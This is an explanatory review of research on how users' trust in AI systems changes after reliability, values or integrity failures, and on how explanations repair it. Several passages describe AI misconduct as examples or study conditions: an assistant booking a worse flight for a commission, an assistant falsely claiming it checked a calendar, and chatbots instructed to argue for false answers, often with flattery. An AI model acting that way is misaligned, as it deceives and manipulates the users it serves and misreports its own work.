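# How users respond to different kinds of AI failure, and how failures should be reported

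## What users trust, and how a failure can break it

Researchers in psychology, engineering and public policy study why people trust artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer their questions, book their travel or write their code, and what people do after a system fails. Engineers first asked such questions about autopilots and factory controllers, long before chatbots, and they took most of their concepts from research on trust between people at work.

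A reliability failure shows a lack of ability or consistency, as when a chatbot gives the wrong dosage for a medicine. In a values failure, the system pursues an aim the user would not accept, as when a chatbot steers a customer to a worse product because its owner earns more on it. An operational failure originates outside the model, for instance in a misconfigured server. Users seldom know which of these has happened, so the cause they attribute to a bad result may differ from the real one. A trust violation is an event that lowers trust because it contradicts what the user expected. Trust repair is whatever a developer or a system does afterwards to regain that trust, such as an apology, an explanation or a demonstrated fix.

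### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most common definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something it cares about, whether or not it can watch or control the other's actions. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so giving a chatbot a credit card number requires much more trust than asking it for a limerick. The definition also covers trust in a company whose customers depend on what it does with their data or money.

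Trust in this sense takes more than predicting behaviour correctly. Mayer and colleagues describe a superior who always punishes people who bring bad news. The superior is entirely predictable, but subordinates don't trust them enough to share bad news.

Reliance is whether people use a system or follow its output. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and names several reasons why trust may not lead to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice from a source they say they trust less. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, whose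 participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. Steady usage after a scandal is therefore poor evidence that users have forgiven it, and a fall in surveyed trust does not show that they have stopped using the system.

Trust can also be too high. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust, which leads people to use a machine where they should not. They call trust below it distrust, which leads people to reject a machine that would have helped. They give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran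 aground. In some paper mills, operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which lost part of the benefit.

This is why more trust is not always better, and why a fall in trust after a failure is not always bad. If users believed that a chatbot never invents references, learning that it does should lower their trust, and a campaign that restored the old level would harm them. Everett and colleagues therefore think it is more important that AI be trustworthy than that people trust it. Calibration also involves more than the overall level of trust. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of a machine or to a particular moment. A user with highly specific trust who finds an arithmetic error in an assistant's answer will check its arithmetic from then on but keep using its translations.

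Researchers disagree about whether distrust is only the low end of trust. Lee and See treat it as trust that falls short of a system's capability. The questionnaire for automation that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has trust and distrust as separate factors, so a person could in principle score low on both. Separating them makes some sense, because a single trust score cannot distinguish a newcomer from someone with a bad experience. Someone who has never tried a booking assistant has little trust in it but no grievance, whereas a customer who was cheated when using one expects to be cheated again. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) make a related point about repairing trust between people, which is that after a violation the offender has to rebuild positive expectations and also overcome negative ones.

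### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes a person seem trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. Skill in one domain does not automatically carry over to another, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge it by past consistency, a sense of justice and whether deeds match words. A firm that sticks rigidly to profit at any cost is consistent, but its customers would not credit it with integrity unless they shared that principle.

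Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with a possible mentor at work. An employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a manager who is honest and knows the company thoroughly but has no particular attachment to him, because she might use the information to help the company at his expense. A kind manager who does not know who should be told what could also damage his career. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when reputation is all there is to go on, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties deal with each other.

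All of this describes people in organisations. Lee and See applied it to machines using three terms from Lee and Moray's 1992 work on trust in automation. Performance, the counterpart of ability, is what the automation does and how reliably. Process, the counterpart of integrity, is how it works, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose, the counterpart of benevolence, is why someone built it and whether it is being used as the designer intended.

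The same mishap can be described in both sets of terms. For example, a traveller asks an AI assistant for a flight on "4/3", meaning the fourth of March, and gets a ticket she can't use.

In one version, the assistant read the date in the American order and booked the third of April. This is a performance failure caused by a lack of ability. She learns something from it about how the assistant handles dates, but very little about anything else.

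In another version, the assistant read the date correctly but passed over the flight that suited her and booked one that landed after her meeting, because that airline pays a commission. This is a failure of benevolence, or purpose. Lee and See expected that an operator who knows the designer's intent will tend to trust the automation to achieve it. That holds when the designer and the user want the same thing, as the designer and pilot of an autopilot both want the plane to land. But an assistant that earns commissions may be doing exactly what its designer intended, and knowing that intent destroys the user's trust. Greater reliability wouldn't help, because an assistant that favours the same airline every time is already predictable, like the superior who punishes messengers.

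Or suppose the assistant misread the date and also told her that it had checked the booking against her calendar when it had not. This is a failure of integrity, because what the assistant said does not match what it did. The category of process fits less well, because an algorithm can be unsuitable or hard to understand without anyone having said anything false. This case is also harder to classify than the other two. Language models make false statements about their own work without any evident plan to deceive, so a developer might record the false report as another reliability failure while the traveller calls it a lie. Everett and colleagues note that sincerity mattered less for early algorithms but has become important for chatbots because of their reputation for "lying".

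### Whether a machine has intentions to judge

Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party whom others perceive as acting with volition. Several philosophers conclude that it cannot apply to software. Everett and colleagues summarise the view that real trust depends on attitudes such as good will, or on the capacity to respond to a commitment, and that an AI system has neither. On this view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair, but it is a confusion to speak of trusting it. One critic calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense".

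One reply is that users judge machines in this way whether or not they should. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Everett and colleagues also distinguish performance trust, which is about whether a system works, from moral trust, which is about whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust requires only that people treat the system as having a moral character, and that is enough for predicting how users will react to a failure.

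Users can reasonably object to a system's priorities without assuming that it has intentions. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues grant that AI agents lack intentionality, but argue that an agent's choices embody its developers' intentions and preferences. Their example is a security robot that patrols a car park. It may work without a fault and still lose people's trust, because its design puts safety above the privacy of the people it films. The link to developers is less direct with present chatbots. Developers reward some outputs over others in training, and the resulting model can favour things that nobody chose. Those priorities still show in the chatbot's behaviour and affect people, and the definition of a values failure requires no more than that.

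The philosophers' worry still has some merit when it comes to blame. Everett and colleagues describe a concern that calling an AI system a trustworthy agent shifts responsibility from the company to its product. The traveller with the commission ticket, for example, has a complaint against whoever arranged the commission.

### The system, its developer and AI in general

A failure can therefore lower trust in more than one thing, and it is easy to measure trust in one and draw conclusions about another. The traveller may stop trusting this assistant, the company behind it, or AI as such. She may distrust the assistant but still trust the company if, for example, she believes that an honest company released a poor product. Spillover is the spread of a judgement from one system to other systems, or to AI in general.

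Workplace research gives a reason to expect that trust in an AI system and trust in its developer respond to different events. Lee and See cite a study by Tan and Tan (2000) in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether employees felt that it supported them and treated them justly. If the same holds for AI, a patch that makes an assistant better with dates would do little to increase trust in a company that customers consider unfair. It may not hold, since an employee knows her supervisor and her firm at first hand, while most chatbot users know the developer only from the news.

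Everett and colleagues report a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI in general. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resource management, so whether people say they trust AI is a poor guide to their trust in any one product. Kox and colleagues expect the car park robot to make people mistrust its developers and deployers too, because people object to the robot's purpose.

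### Why values failures might cost more

Social psychologists have long argued that one dishonest act harms a reputation more than one incompetent act, an argument Reeder and Brewer set out in 1979. As Kim and colleagues explain it, people assume that a highly competent person can perform at any level, depending on effort and circumstances, while an incompetent person can only perform badly. A poor performance is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, because both kinds of people produce it. But people also assume that a dishonest person will behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching, while an honest person does not cheat, so they treat a single act of cheating as proof of dishonesty. In Kim and colleagues' example, someone who hits one home run is still seen as a home run hitter after later strikeouts, and someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler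 no matter how many honest months follow.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the traveller starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that her assistant is careless and a 10% chance that it is dishonest. If careless assistants get 3% of bookings wrong and careful ones get 1% wrong, a single wrong booking raises her estimate that hers is careless to 25%. If dishonest assistants cheat on 10% of bookings and honest ones on 0.1%, a single proven case of cheating raises her estimate that hers is dishonest to about 92%.

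Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov explain the asymmetry more simply in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions in the morality and ability domains*. People give more weight to behaviour they believe is rare, and they believe both great ability and immorality are rare. Values failures may also damage trust more because they may lower judgements of skill. In the first of four experiments in *If Immoral Then Unable* (January 2026), participants made up good and bad behaviours relating to morality or ability, then rated the morality behaviours for ability and the ability behaviours for morality. Immoral acts lowered judgements of ability more than incompetent acts lowered judgements of morality.

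The evidence is mixed even for judgments of people. Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, did not find the asymmetry in three experiments. Students in Lund read about eight fictitious neighbours, one act at a time, and rated them on a slider from 0 to 100 after each act. Over ten acts, mostly cold neighbours lost 22 points of warmth and mostly warm ones gained 19, a difference that could be due to chance. For competence, mostly competent neighbours gained 18 points and mostly incompetent ones lost 20. When the students then predicted the neighbours' future behaviour, warm acts influenced their predictions more than cold ones did.

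This is a serious result, though the acts were mild (in one, a neighbour falsely blamed a late bus) and coldness is not quite the same as dishonesty. The effect of an act on how people judge the actor may depend on its severity. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* cites an experiment by Trafimow and Schneider in which a single dishonest act led most people to describe the actor as dishonest. But the paper's own hypothesis for moderate traits was that people readily expect a moral person to lapse. If they do, a small unfair act is weak evidence that someone is an unfair person.

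Values failures may damage trust in AI more than ability failures do, but this is still a hypothesis. Kox and colleagues tested it with one accident and two explanations, and found that trust was harder to repair when the accident was explained as a choice than as an error. The argument calls for particular caution with machines because it depends on how often people think a good one errs. If the traveller believes that a sound assistant misreads a date once in 3,000 bookings rather than once in 100, the same wrong ticket raises her estimate of the chance that the assistant is careless to about 91%, and the asymmetry almost disappears. By Kox and colleagues' account, research on whether people do expect more of machines than of other people is mixed. They also cite an experiment in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure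 of integrity or benevolence. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an algorithm falls quickly after a visible error, especially on tasks that people consider easy, which would include reading a date.

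## Wrong answers: how mistakes change trust and reliance

People often prefer human judgement to a formula that predicts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five experiments, participants could earn money by relying on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model predicted better than the humans in all five, but participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

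### Algorithm aversion

In the first experiment, 361 people at a laboratory of the Wharton School, an American business school, played the part of admissions officers. They used application details such as test scores, work experience and essay quality to predict how well real students had done on the school's master's course. Each prediction was a percentile rank among classmates, based on a combination of grades, the respect of fellow students and success at work. Participants also learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the same kinds of details about hundreds of past students.

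The experimenters randomly divided participants into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the student's true percentile after each. A second group made no forecasts but saw the model's forecasts and the true percentiles. A third made its own forecasts and saw both the model's and the true percentiles, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then made ten forecasts, worth a dollar each if they fell within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

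This choice measures reliance, since money depended on it. People who had seen the model perform chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts. They also reported less confidence in it, so stated trust and reliance fell together. The result was the same in another of the experiments, where the human alternative was an anonymous earlier participant, so vanity about one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

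An example with invented numbers shows why the choice is a mistake. Suppose the model comes within five percentiles three times in ten and the participant twice in ten. In the practice round, she will see the model miss ten or eleven of the 15 students. That may be far worse than she expected, so her trust in it should fall. But in the paid round, the model would still earn her about $3, while her own forecasts would earn about $2. Her lower trust may be well calibrated, but the choice also depends on how accurate her own forecasts are, and they are worse than the model's.

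Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after the same mistake. In their example, a driver who chooses a bad detour goes on trusting his own judgement, but one whose satnav suggested the detour becomes reluctant to use it again. The reason is less clear. Earlier writers had suggested that people want perfect forecasts, or that they expect a human to learn from experience but not a formula, but Dietvorst and colleagues note that these suggestions came mostly from anecdote. The first would fit the arithmetic in the example of the traveller's wrong ticket, where an error is stronger evidence against a machine if people expected it to make almost none.

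The preference may also lead to worse forecasts outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same team, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors. This correlation may not be causal, since better-run firms may both forecast well and buy better tools.

### Severe errors and late errors

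The Wharton students saw many small misses, whereas Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied the severity and timing of a single error. In their study, 364 people recruited online imagined themselves either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures. Each person saw 14 images with an AI classifier's verdicts. In most groups, one verdict was a false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came first, last or at a random point in between, and it was severe or mild based on earlier ratings by 117 other people. Control groups saw no error. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

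Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. The gap between severe and mild errors was wider when the error was on the last image, where trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a mild one.

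These effects are modest. Freel and colleagues report a partial eta squared (a measure of how much of the variation in ratings a factor explains) of 0.04 for severity, but their test statistic implies only about 0.01. When they left out the groups that saw no error, the effects of severity and timing were still just significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047), but the extra damage from a severe error at the end was not (p = 0.08).

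Late errors may look worse because people rate the classifier straight after seeing them. Someone who sees a mistake on the first image sees 13 correct verdicts before giving a rating, and some participants said that these had changed their minds. The experiment does not show whether the difference would last until the next day. Freel and colleagues worry that companies could exploit this effect by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well. The robot studies they review had mixed results on timing. In one, a failure at the end of a task did the most damage, and in another it was a severe error at the beginning.

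The evidence that people are more forgiving of AI errors when less is at stake is limited. Freel and colleagues infer this because a severe final error, compared with no error, lowered trust by a significant 0.85 points in the military scenario but by a non-significant 0.55 points in the social media scenario. That contrast doesn't establish a difference between the two scenarios, and the study found no significant effect of scenario overall. The stakes were also hypothetical, as no real base or child was at risk.

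The study also measured only stated trust, and participants never had to decide whether to act on a verdict. In older research that Freel and colleagues cite, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

### Following a chatbot that is always wrong

Unlike a forecasting formula or an image classifier, present chatbots can argue for their answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much a chatbot's bad record protects people from being persuaded by its arguments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

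The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people adopted its answer. Some groups saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

| Adviser and final question | Correct answers shown? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
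|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: chatbot, a question the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: chatbot, a question the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: chatbot, a question the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: chatbot, a question the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
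| Experiment 4: chatbot, a question the participant felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: human, a question the participant felt sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people were not shown the correct answers, the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on whether they accepted its answer. In Experiment 3, where the chatbot's last answer was false for everyone, 48% accepted it after four wrong answers and 38% after four right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people were shown the correct answers, they learned from them, and only 21% followed a chatbot with a bad record, which was not reliably more than would have switched by chance.

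In Experiment 1, the chatbot still influenced participants after making four errors, but the 61% figure overstates that influence. The participants were close to guessing, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. The chatbot's last answer was also right for about half the participants, so following it did not always mean accepting a falsehood.

In that same group, stated trust did not match reliance. Just after 61% of participants had adopted the chatbot's answer, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7. In Experiment 2, people who never saw the correct answers still rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale), yet they followed both equally.

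The chatbot gave wrong answers because the researchers had told it which answer to defend and allowed it to give false information. The same model could answer correctly without that instruction. Participants saw only its advice and a warning that the adviser might not always be correct. They rated how likely it was that wrong statements were accidental errors, and how likely it was that they came from an instruction to mislead. The always-wrong chatbot in Experiment 1 scored 5.7 for error and 5.9 for deception. Participants had noticed that it was unreliable but couldn't tell why. The results therefore describe reactions to a string of wrong answers with an unknown cause. They don't show how people would treat a chatbot they knew was working against them, or how often chatbots mislead people without being instructed to.

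Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so participants had little reason to resist. The earlier experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and the last used GPT-5.

In a small laboratory study, people followed a chatbot's bad advice in their actions as well as in their answers. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, and the task instructions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice,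 which must have encouraged obedience. Still, the study shows that a person can doubt advice and follow it anyway.

### The same mistake by a person

Algorithm aversion implies that people punish machines more than humans for the same error. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of an academic paper with the same title, describes two experiments whose results on reliance support this. Participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI system or a human expert. The adviser gave several accurate estimates, then made a large error and in some groups apologised. The experimenters measured reliance as the weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). For example, someone who first guessed 70 kilograms, heard 80 and settled on 75 gave the advice a weight of 0.5.

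After an error and an apology, the weight people gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI adviser and 0.34 for the human. The drop for AI was larger when people judged weight, which has a correct answer, than when they judged attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. The experiments found no supported difference between AI and human advisers in the drop in people's stated confidence, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect. These figures come second-hand from a company that sells AI services and deserve less confidence than the others here. They were also measured after the apology, so they combine the damage from the error with any repair from the apology.

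Mistakes can reduce people's reliance on a machine more than their reliance on a human adviser, yet still leave them relying on the machine at least as much. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 263 people took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. Agreement with the chatbot was 35 percentage points lower when its record was half wrong than when it was perfect, while agreement with the human adviser was only 6 points lower. This difference is consistent with algorithm aversion. But the chatbot started from a much higher level: in the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Even with a half-wrong record it persuaded 55%, at least as many as the human advisers did.

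The comparison is not a clean test of prejudice against machines, because the researchers did not tell participants who was advising them. Nearly all of those talking to GPT-5 recognised it as AI, but about half of those talking to a person also thought they were talking to AI. Human advisers also had to defend answers they often did not understand, and Jones and colleagues suspect that the advisers' clumsy explanations kept them from getting credit for correct answers. If so, the human advisers did poorly more because of how they argued than because they were human.

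### Why people leave one system and follow another

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants stopped relying on a good forecaster after seeing it make mistakes, while many of Jones and colleagues' participants kept following a bad adviser. The experiments best support feedback as the explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions task showed the true percentile beside every forecast, which made errors hard to miss. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random in their third experiment, and it cut agreement with the always-wrong chatbot from 48% to 21%. Other explanations rest on comparisons between studies that also differed in other ways.

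Without feedback, people can detect an error only from what they already know. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot arguing for the truth had almost no advantage over one arguing for a falsehood when participants were 50% confident in their answer. At 90% confidence the advantage was about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were right became harder to mislead. Similarly, when Lit and colleagues studied security advice, participants were most suspicious of bad advice about encryption and screen locks, which clashed with their knowledge or intuition. They mostly accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's reason, that one program might catch what another missed, agreed with what they already believed.

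People could catch a chatbot's errors without coming to distrust it. In the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with participants who never saw the correct answers, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones over the first four conversations. They were evidently resisting some of the false answers, yet in the fifth conversation they relied on the always-wrong chatbot as much as others relied on the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot is bad.

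To stop relying on an AI that makes mistakes, people also need an alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could choose a human forecaster instead, and they made that choice once, in advance. Jones and colleagues' participants had only their own judgement, which was right on 49% of the questions in the first experiment, no better than chance. Even so, those who were confident in their answers and had seen the chatbot fail mostly rejected it. Lit and colleagues' participants could not open a browser to look anything up, so most of them had no alternative.

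Unlike a statistical model that only outputs a percentile, a chatbot can also persuade people to follow its advice despite its past errors. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message with the chatbot's answer and no argument. After they had learned that these messages were always wrong, 6% followed the last one, compared with 21% of those who had a conversation. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success, though people who start to agree may also receive more compliments as a result.

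Stakes might explain part of the conflict, but none of these studies varied real stakes. Participants in the admissions task could earn up to $10 for accuracy, those in the study by Jones and colleagues earned nothing for it, and the military operators were imagining the danger. People may well check more carefully when their own money or health is at risk. They may also be less able to check, since a patient seldom knows more about a drug interaction than about a physics puzzle.

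### Users who cannot check the answer

People usually ask a chatbot about a legal deadline or a skin rash because they don't know the answer, so they are in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, as with advice on diet or investments, or hard to interpret. Someone whose job application is rejected may learn little about how well the chatbot helped to write it. Some questions, such as what an estranged friend was thinking, never get a definite answer.

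Such a user judges an assistant by the errors she notices, which are mostly in subjects she knows. If it books a flight for the wrong date, she will find out by the time she gets to the airport, but she may never learn that it passed over a better flight to earn a commission. A harmless reliability failure can therefore reduce her trust more than a serious values failure. Feeling confident doesn't protect her much either. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

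People can lose trust in human advisers, too, after seeing a mistake, even if it is corrected and does no harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with a simulated human adviser, who sometimes had an AI assistant. In some groups, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and then either the adviser or the AI corrected the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable, but those who had seen the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. The AI gained no trust by catching the mistake, though with participants split across six groups, the study could easily have missed a small gain. It also measured ratings and intentions, not actual return visits. The AI never made the mistake in any group, so we can't tell from this study whether people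 would have judged an AI more harshly.

Users lose trust only over errors they notice, so a developer has a commercial reason to make mistakes harder to spot. The developer may also be the only party with enough test results to know how often its system is wrong. Publishing an error rate would give users some of the feedback they lack, but much less than participants received in the study by Jones and colleagues. Those participants saw the correct answer to their own question immediately after the conversation, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues leave to future work whether a general warning, or a correction that arrives weeks later, would change what users do.

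## The same accident explained as an error or as a choice

A user who can't tell why a system failed has to rely on an explanation, usually from the system itself or the company that made it. Kox and colleagues tested how much that explanation matters. Their participants went through the same accident twice and heard it explained once as an error and once as a deliberate choice.

### The guide and the explosion

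The 44 participants were students, nearly all Dutch. Each played a scout in a computer simulation that looked like a first-person shooter, with orders to search a forest or a deserted village for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. The area contained hidden explosives. A guide with a sensor for detecting them walked ahead and gave directions through the student's headphones, and the student had to stay close behind. Half the students had a human soldier as their guide and half had a four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room controlled both, but the students with the robot believed it was acting on its own.

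The guide's first instruction led the student safely past an explosive. After the second, there was an explosion a few metres ahead, which startled the student but did no harm. Afterwards, in one mission, the guide admitted giving wrong advice and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because "we were losing time". Both times, it acknowledged that its advice had put the student in danger. Each student heard both explanations, one per mission, and the order varied.

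The students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. They gave the first rating after the safe stretch and the second right after the explosion. They gave the third after the explanation and one more instruction, but before they knew whether that instruction was good.

### How much trust came back

The table gives the average ratings for both types of guide together. The last column shows the points regained after the explanation as a share of the points lost in the explosion. These shares are approximate because the averages are rounded to one decimal place.

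| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 100% |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 89% |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 22% |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | None (a further 0.5 points lost) |
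| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

Before the students heard any explanation, the explosion lowered their ratings of the guide's ability about twice as much as their ratings of its benevolence and integrity. Their belief in its benevolence (that it cared about their safety) recovered when the guide blamed its sensor, but fell even further when it said that it had put speed first.

Kox and colleagues say that the error explanation "repaired" all three qualities, by which they mean that the ratings rose significantly afterwards, not that they recovered fully. The students' rating of the guide's ability was still a whole point lower than before the explosion, having regained less than two fifths of what it had lost. The partial recovery seems reasonable, since a guide with a weak sensor may well miss the next explosive too.

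The researchers had expected ratings of the guide's ability to recover less if it admitted to a weak sensor and more if it claimed to have made a deliberate choice. The ratings rose by about half a point after either explanation. Some of that rise may have come simply from a few more minutes of walking without an explosion, but the study can't show how much, because every student heard an explanation. Time alone can't explain the benevolence results, though, because the two missions followed the same course and the benevolence ratings moved in opposite directions.

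### Other differences between the explanations

The explanations differed in more than the cause they gave for the accident. The guide that said "I failed to advise you correctly" admitted fault, and Kox and colleagues think this may have worked as an apology. The guide that chose the faster route admitted the danger but defended its decision. It might have done better if it had said that it made the wrong choice and regretted it, so some of the gap between the two guides may be due to the missing regret.

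Blaming the sensor also let the students hold something other than the guide responsible. One wrote that the human guide "trusted his device". Some students also separated the robot from its sensor, even though the sensor was part of it. They could therefore think well of the guide's judgement while accepting that its equipment was poor.

The timing of the explanation may have hurt trust in the guide that made a choice. The guide revealed only after the explosion that the student's safety was not its first priority, and Kox and colleagues suggest that this looked like withholding information. If so, its perceived integrity may have failed to recover because it had not disclosed its priorities earlier, regardless of what the students thought of them.

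The guide's choice to hurry was also a mild one, because speed was part of the students' own orders and the guide gained nothing by it. Kox and colleagues designed it this way because they consider greedy or deceitful robots unrealistic. A chatbot that recommends a worse product for a commission has a much weaker excuse, so users may well react more strongly to it, but this experiment can't show how much more. Soldiers, though, might have been more understanding than students about putting the mission first.

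The sample of 44 students is small, and Kox and colleagues advise caution about the pattern across the three ratings. Each student also heard both explanations, and students trusted the guide less overall in their second mission, whichever explanation they heard. The cleanest comparison is therefore between students in their first mission, who had not yet heard the other explanation. Their ratings averaged 3.6 with the error explanation and 3.4 with the choice explanation. That difference is in the same direction, but the averages include ratings made before the guide explained anything, which makes it smaller.

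The experiment also measured only what students thought of the guide. They had to follow it regardless, so their reliance could not change. They liked the guide less when the accident was explained as its choice, but the difference in their willingness to take it on another mission (2.5 against 3.0 on average) was not statistically significant.

### Robots and humans in a lending game

Kox and colleagues found no difference in how students judged the robot and human guides. For both, ratings of benevolence ended at 3.8 after the error explanation and 2.7 after the choice explanation. However, only 22 students had each type of guide, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Students also rated the human guide only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot, and neither guide could respond to anything they said.

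Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have found differences between robots and humans, though not consistent ones. They used a lending game, which 44 people played in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022). Each participant started with $50 of real money and lent some of it every round to a partner, who earned more by collecting boxes in a virtual maze and promised to pay back a certain amount. The partner was either a person in another room or a small humanoid robot on the desk. In both cases, the researchers had recorded the partner's moves in advance.

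In two of the five rounds, the partner paid back less than it had promised. For some participants, it fell short because it ran into buildings and searched areas with no boxes, a failure of ability. For others, it collected mainly red boxes, which made money only for itself, a failure of benevolence. For the rest, it played well but broke its promise for no visible reason, a failure of integrity. The repayment was the same in all three cases, so only the reason for the loss varied, as with the explosion. Here, though, participants had to work out the reason from what they saw.

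Alarcon and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of the robot and the human, but participants lent more money to the robot after the bad rounds. The study split 44 people across six combinations of partner and failure, about seven in each, and the researchers call it underpowered. They also suspect that a robot keeping money for itself confused people, since it has no use for money.

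*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) reports on the wider project, which had more than 1,100 participants, most of them online. When people played in person, the robot's overall trustworthiness fell further than the human's after failures of ability and benevolence. In an online version, the human lost more trust than the robot. The project found no difference between the robot and the human in either version when the partner broke its promise without a visible reason. Alarcon suggests that people apply their assumptions about machines only when they can see why something went wrong.

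*Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) found differences between robot and human partners in all three ratings of trustworthiness, but none in how people behaved in the game. A bias in questionnaire ratings may therefore have little effect on whom people entrust with their money.

Kox and colleagues had expected a difference between robots and humans partly because of another experiment by this group. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) measured emotion. Participants' positive feelings fell more when a robot was incompetent than when a human was, and more when a human was selfish or dishonest than when a robot was. A drop in positive feelings may be a step towards distrust, but people can be upset with a partner they still expect to do well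 next time.

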